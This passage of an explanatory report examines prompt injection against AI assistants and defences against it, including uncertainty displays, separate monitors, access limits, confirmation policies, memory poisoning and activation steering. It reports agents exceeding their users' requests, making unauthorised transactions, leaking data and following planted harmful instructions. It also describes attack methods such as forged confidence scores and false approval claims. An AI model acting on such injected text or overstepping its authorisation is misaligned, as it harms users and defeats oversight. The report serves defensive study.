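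Later results are less encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing measures may have worsened automation bias, and notes alert fatigue among doctors. In the experiment with the cartoon dog, the group that had to write a reply to each alert followed manipulative suggestions slightly more often than the group that could dismiss the alerts. That difference could be due to chance, but requiring a reply clearly had no large benefit. The interface accepted any text, so people could type a word or two without thinking.

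Asking people to answer first suits questions on which they already have an opinion. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The customer with the dead bank card has no number in mind, so asking her to guess one would only annoy her. People who answer first may still give up a correct answer, as many did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where everyone answered before talking to the adviser.

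Good questions may do more than forced effort to help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe research by Danry and colleagues in which people judged a claim's logic better when an AI presented its assessment as a question than when it explained its assessment or gave none. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations help people reject wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. A useful question for the customer would be "Does this match the number on your card?"

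### Showing how sure the assistant is

Most assistants carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every answer, so it can't help users tell wrong answers from right ones. Expressed uncertainty could help in principle, if the assistant expressed more of it in wrong answers than in right ones.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty, with 192 people and eight hard medical questions. The AI answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the AI's uncertainty as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading behind individual words. Participants could search the web or follow links before choosing an answer.

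| Uncertainty display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The differences between the groups in the last column and in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Shading individual words made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, so it increased over-reliance rather than general distrust.

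The uncertainty displays did not measurably slow people down, but showing a score for each step reduced checking. People clicked a link on about 56% of questions and searched the web on 34% when they saw no uncertainty display, compared with 32% and 25% when they saw a score for each step. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people judged the answer's reliability from the scores and saw less need for outside sources. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model that was often overconfident, so a better-calibrated model might produce better results.

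Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which the wording "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while a more impersonal phrase was less effective. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. This may be the same general caution as in Li and Aral's experiment, where highlighting lowered trust.

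Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. These had small effects on people's ratings, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Before learning this, participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment cannot show whether an accurate label would have helped.

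The eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what the AI's confidence label meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work. She said, "So I wouldn't need to do that", although the label was supposed to guide her own checking.

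### When the attacker controls the warning

Even a well-designed cue inside the assistant may fail during an attack. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, two of the three displays used scores that the model had produced as text. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page to make a model give a false phone number could also instruct it to report 99% confidence in that number. The attacker could add a convincing explanation or links. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust even when one was broken or irrelevant.

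The shading behind words is harder to fake because software calculates it from the probability the model gives each word. But those probabilities measure how predictable the text is given what the model has read. A model that copies a phone number from a fraudster's page will probably give every digit a high probability, because the number is in its input. The shading would then make the false number look safe, even though the attacker had not tampered with the display.

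A compromised assistant can leave out a warning it would normally give, or it can invent one. The ChatGPhish attack used a false security alert inside ChatGPT as bait. People who learn to act quickly on alerts in an assistant's window may become easier to deceive with a forged one.

A cue is safer if it comes from somewhere the attacker has not reached:

| Cue | Where it comes from | What an attacker who controls the reply can do |
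|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence or explanation | The assistant | Dictate it |
| Links | The assistant | Choose pages that seem to agree |
| Alert from a separate monitor | Another program that reads the chat | Word the reply to avoid detection |
| Second assistant's answer | Another model | Nothing directly, but the same planted page may mislead it |
| The user's own earlier answer | The user | Argue against it |
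| Number printed on the bank card | The bank | Nothing |

In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a separate monitoring model decides when the dog barks, so an attacker who takes over the chatbot cannot simply switch the dog off. But the separation is incomplete. The monitor is also a language model, and it reads the chatbot's replies, so a reply could contain text intended to mislead it. It has to read every conversation, which creates another store of private information to protect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that the monitor should run on the user's own device and that outsiders should audit it, since a program that can steer people away from bad advice can also steer them towards it. DISARM, as tested, is less independent, because its tags depend on the manipulative chatbot reporting its own tactics truthfully.

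The number on the bank card has none of these weaknesses. The bank printed it before the customer asked her question, and nothing on a web page can change it. But she has to get it without the assistant's help. If she asks the assistant to confirm that the number matches the bank's website, or follows a link from the assistant to that website, she is relying on the assistant again. Turning over the card or typing an address she already knows takes only a few seconds.

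## What can the system do when the user cannot tell?

A customer can check a phone number against her bank card, but she has nothing to check when an attack gives no sign of itself, as in the Grok leak. Designers therefore also assume that an attacker will sometimes gain influence over the assistant, and they limit what the assistant can do when that happens. Similarly, companies train staff to recognise con artists, but they also make sure that one deceived employee can't empty the company's account. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted this comparison in March 2026, having previously treated prompt injection mainly as an input-filtering problem.

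### The assumption behind each measure

A user who asks for a summary takes several things for granted, and different measures protect different assumptions:

| What the user assumes | Measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only she gives the assistant instructions | Separate her instructions from retrieved text | The text contains false facts |
| A task involves only the data it needs | Limit access to data and tools | An attacker misuses the remaining access |
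| Links in a reply come from the assistant, and reading a page sends nothing out | Restrict links and images from outside pages | The reply contains a false statement in plain text |
| Her saved preferences came from her | Let her see and delete memories | A planted entry looks like her own |
| Nothing important happens without her agreement | Ask for confirmation | She cannot judge the request |

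David C explained that labelling outside text and training the model to put the user's instructions first lower the risk without removing it. Other software can add checks before and after the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier can also block dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both checks independently. If each check missed 5% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 0.25% would get through. But text that looks harmless may lead to an action that also looks harmless. If half of the attacks that passed the first check also passed the second, 2.5% would get through.

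Limits on access work even if nobody recognises the attack. An assistant summarising a software project does not need to read the user's mail. If the system withholds the mailbox during that task, no text in the project can make the assistant read it. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. Removing either ability helps, but some useful tasks need both, such as finding an invoice and paying it. In that case, a designer can restrict payments to suppliers already on file and cap the amount.

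ChatGPhish worked partly because the ChatGPT website made links from an outside page clickable and loaded the page's images. A website can instead show such links as plain text, with the name of the page they came from, and load images only from approved servers. The user can still see where a claim came from, but the attacker's content no longer looks like a message from OpenAI. The software can also stop an assistant from opening web addresses that contain private data.

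Asking the user to confirm an action is worthwhile when the action has serious consequences and she can judge it. She can judge a payment if she sees the recipient's account details and whether she has paid that account before, provided this information comes from the bank's records and not from the assistant. If the system also asks about every harmless action, she may start approving requests out of habit.

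OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the effect of a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when an agent must get the user's approval. OpenAI gave its agents workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). An agent can easily pause before a purchase, but it may leak data in a message that seems routine.

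These tests measured mistakes in confusing situations more than resistance to attackers. The policy is also part of the model's input, so a compromised model might ignore it. Payments are safer if separate software enforces the pause.

### Memory: Microsoft's measures for Copilot

Microsoft lists four protections for Copilot against prompt injection, including injections that try to plant memories. It filters out known attack patterns, separates user instructions from outside content, lets users see and control stored memories, and monitors for new kinds of attack.

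Separation does little against a "Summarize with AI" button, whose request arrives as the user's own message. Filtering can help, since all the prompts Microsoft found contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations". Microsoft gives companies' security teams queries that search email and Teams messages for links to AI assistants that contain such words, and that show who clicked the links. People also use these words innocently, so a match does not prove an attack, but it is a reason to check the user's saved memories.

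Copilot users can read and delete their saved memories in settings, or turn the feature off. But Microsoft writes that people who suspected manipulation "wouldn't know how to check or fix it". Even those who find the list have to recognise the planted entry, and a note that the user considers a certain website reliable looks much like a note that she prefers short reports.

Users could judge a memory entry more easily if it showed when it was saved and which page or link led to it. The assistant could also ask before saving a claim about a company. This would meet both conditions for a useful confirmation, because the memory could affect many later answers and the user knows whether she meant to save it. Deleting the entry weeks later would not reverse any decisions it had already influenced.

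Microsoft gives no success rate for any of the four protections, so it is unclear how well they would stop new attacks.

### Is prompt injection unavoidable?

All these measures reduce the risk, but some researchers doubt that any combination can remove it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data misses part of the problem. For example, an agent might receive an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden instruction, and the agent should pay only if the approval is real. If the agent believes all such claims, it will pay fraudulent refunds, but it can't ignore them all without also refusing genuine ones.

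Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its context, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms it may pass. They extend the theory from disclosing information to any action an agent takes. In their account, an attacker supplies a false value for one of these features, such as a sender or a permission, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

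Their formal argument compares two situations. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced exactly the same evidence and the action is harmful. The agent cannot tell the situations apart, so it must act with the same probability $p$ in both. Its two error rates therefore satisfy

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts during the attack}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{blocks the genuine request}} = 1.$$

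At least one of these rates is 50% or higher. An agent that always responds the same way to the same evidence gets one of the two situations wrong every time.

The theorem is sound, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the agent sees identical evidence in two situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not proved that such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. The word "always" in the title therefore rests on an informal argument that attackers can keep inventing new contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This argument is convincing for an agent that handles all of someone's email, but much less so for one that can only pay suppliers on a fixed list.

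The theorem also doesn't measure how much harm the errors cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 such refund requests is fraudulent and would cost the company $20,000. Holding every request for checking is worthwhile if the delay costs less than about $20 per genuine request. If the agent can then look up the approval in the company's own records, the evidence differs between the two situations and the theorem no longer applies. The agent can also settle the matter by asking the user, but only if she knows something the attacker did not supply.

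Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, in 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised it to send anything. The original emails got the assistant to send a message in 0.67% of scenarios. When an AI attacker could revise its email after each failure, for up to 45 attempts per scenario, the rate rose to 96.7%. But the assistant was instructed to act directly when sending was appropriate, without asking the user. The test therefore shows how badly an agent can fail without confirmation, but it doesn't measure how much confirmation would help.

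Another of their tests used pairs of emails that were identical except for one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two detection programs from Meta could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The programs saw only the emails, so they could not check the claim against what the user had said.

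When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 model replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained the false claim and 49.8% of those that didn't. A version trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. The false claim raised the reply rate by only three or four points, so the main problem was that the models did more than the user had asked.

Clear limits made agents less likely to contact outsiders without approval. In a further 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined an authorised task with a request to write to someone outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user's instructions also required approval for external messages, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The test involved no attacker, but a system that blocked messages to unapproved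 outside addresses would also stop an attacker from using those addresses.

### Does it matter where an instruction appears?

If agents must act on some outside text, it matters which text they follow most readily. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed identically worded instructions in 36 places an agent might read, including web pages, calendar entries, chat messages and program files. They counted only cases where the agent had read the instruction. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed harmful instructions 2.6 times as often in documentation, such as a project's introductory page or to-do list, as in code or data files.

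Nearly all of this difference came from two of the seven harmful tasks: listing every file in the project for later collection, and writing database code with a security flaw. On average, GPT-5.4 did these two tasks about 71% of the time when the instruction was in documentation and 22% when it was elsewhere. For the other five, which included deleting a system file, the rates were about 2% and 3%. The instruction's location seems to matter most when the request could pass for ordinary programming work. Programmers normally follow documentation, so an agent that ignored it entirely would often fail at its job.

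GPT-5.4 listed the files every time the instruction was in the user's own prompt, which is where a "Summarize with AI" button puts its request. The riskiest places for an instruction also varied between agents, so a defence designed around one model's behaviour may not suit another. Judging text by who could have written it would be more reliable, and by that standard a to-do list that any stranger can edit should have no more authority than a stranger's email.

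Guo and colleagues also found that when attacks failed in tasks using tools such as email and banking, GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected the attacker's instruction in 33.2% of cases and ignored it in the rest. Ignoring it protects the user this time, but she doesn't learn that a page or email she may use again contains an attack.

Another approach changes the model's internal processing. In Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, "trust" means a model's readiness to act on claims it cannot verify. The researchers created 2,000 conversations with two possible replies each. Both replies did what the user had asked, but only one relied on an unverified claim, such as the user's profession. From these pairs they learned a direction $v_\ell$ for each layer of the model, and then shifted the layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, by

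$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell.$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the model rely less on such claims. With $\alpha = -2$, the success rate of planted instructions against Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, fell from 33.6% to 7.1% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. The attacks became less successful only when the researchers shifted the activations for text returned by tools as well as for the user's messages.

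With $\alpha = -1$, the method made most of the six models only slightly less useful on ordinary tasks, but the losses were larger at $-2$. The method lowers $p$ in the equation above, so it may also cause an agent to ignore a genuine approval in an email. Lasnier and colleagues suggest using different settings for different sources, such as a verified user and a web page. That would require access to the model's internals, and they have not shown how well it would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

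### How often do attacks still succeed?

The strongest assistants now resist most attacks in tests, but the results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. OpenAI reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, for 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

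Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, matched or improved on Claude Fable 5 in every prompt-injection test. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. Success rates vary greatly by type of task. VentureBeat reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, but attackers eventually succeeded in 57.1% of tests in which it operated a graphical interface with safeguards on.

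| Assistant | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 per scenario | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average for one | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 | Coding, one fixed wording | One per run | 0.6% | Guo and colleagues |
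| Claude Opus 5 | Office workflow, one fixed wording | One per run | 2.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding, one fixed wording | One per run | 67.0% | Guo and colleagues |

These figures do not form a ranking, because the tests differ in difficulty and in which safeguards were on. Anthropic notes that models usually do worse against attacks from competitions in which they were targets, because people tailor attacks to them. Low success rates can also be misleading when a test uses one fixed wording or only attacks in direct chats. In a separate test by Guo and colleagues, standard wordings never succeeded against GPT-5.4, but wording that another model had learned to write succeeded in a third of 30 cases. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in direct chats well but failed more often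 when the attack came through tools and outside content.

A low failure rate still matters at scale because a failed attempt costs the attacker almost nothing. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
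| 1% | 14% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Real attack attempts are not fully independent. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attackers beat Opus 4.6's graphical interface 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Independent attempts would have reached that level after eight. Evidently, some situations resisted repeated attacks while others failed quickly.

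When an attacker sends one email to 1,000 people who use the same assistant, the email may work on nearly all of them or on none. At a 0.1% success rate, the average is one victim per 1,000 emails, but the losses may come in rare, large batches. An operator can limit a batch by blocking the email once it discovers the attack. Limits on tools reduce the loss from each successful attack. If an agent can pay at most $200 without separate approval, a successful attack on its payments costs far less than if it can empty the account.

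### Who should be responsible?

Microsoft advises users to guard against recommendation poisoning by inspecting links before clicking, reading prompts carefully, reviewing their assistant's saved memories and questioning suspicious recommendations. The best argument for relying on users is that they have information the provider lacks. Only the user knows whether she meant to pay a supplier, how much a mistake would harm her and whether she wants an assistant that can read her mail. A provider that made all these decisions for her would block some legitimate tasks, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument implies.

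The case for holding providers responsible is that they can detect and fix problems that users cannot see. A user doesn't see an image request that reveals her address, and she may never learn that a click changed her assistant's memory. The provider can log these events, compare them across many accounts and correct a flaw for everyone. It also chooses the default settings and benefits when people connect more of their data. If users bear all the losses, the provider has less reason to spend money on protection or accept a less convenient product. The experiments on compromised assistants strengthen this case, because most participants missed the attacks and those who described themselves as careful did no better.

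The case for holding the provider responsible is stronger for anything that happens out of the user's sight, including access between tools, automatic image loading and changes to memory, because it makes little sense to hold users responsible for checks they could not make. Users can reasonably take responsibility for their own intentions and for decisions they have independent evidence about. Companies that deploy assistants also have duties, since they decide which staff accounts an agent can use and can search their own email for malicious links.

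Approvals are the hardest case. The employee in Sotiropoulos's supplier example had only the compromised assistant's information to rely on, so blaming her for approving the payment would be harsh. If the approval screen had also shown that the account number differed from the one in the signed contract, she would bear much more of the responsibility.
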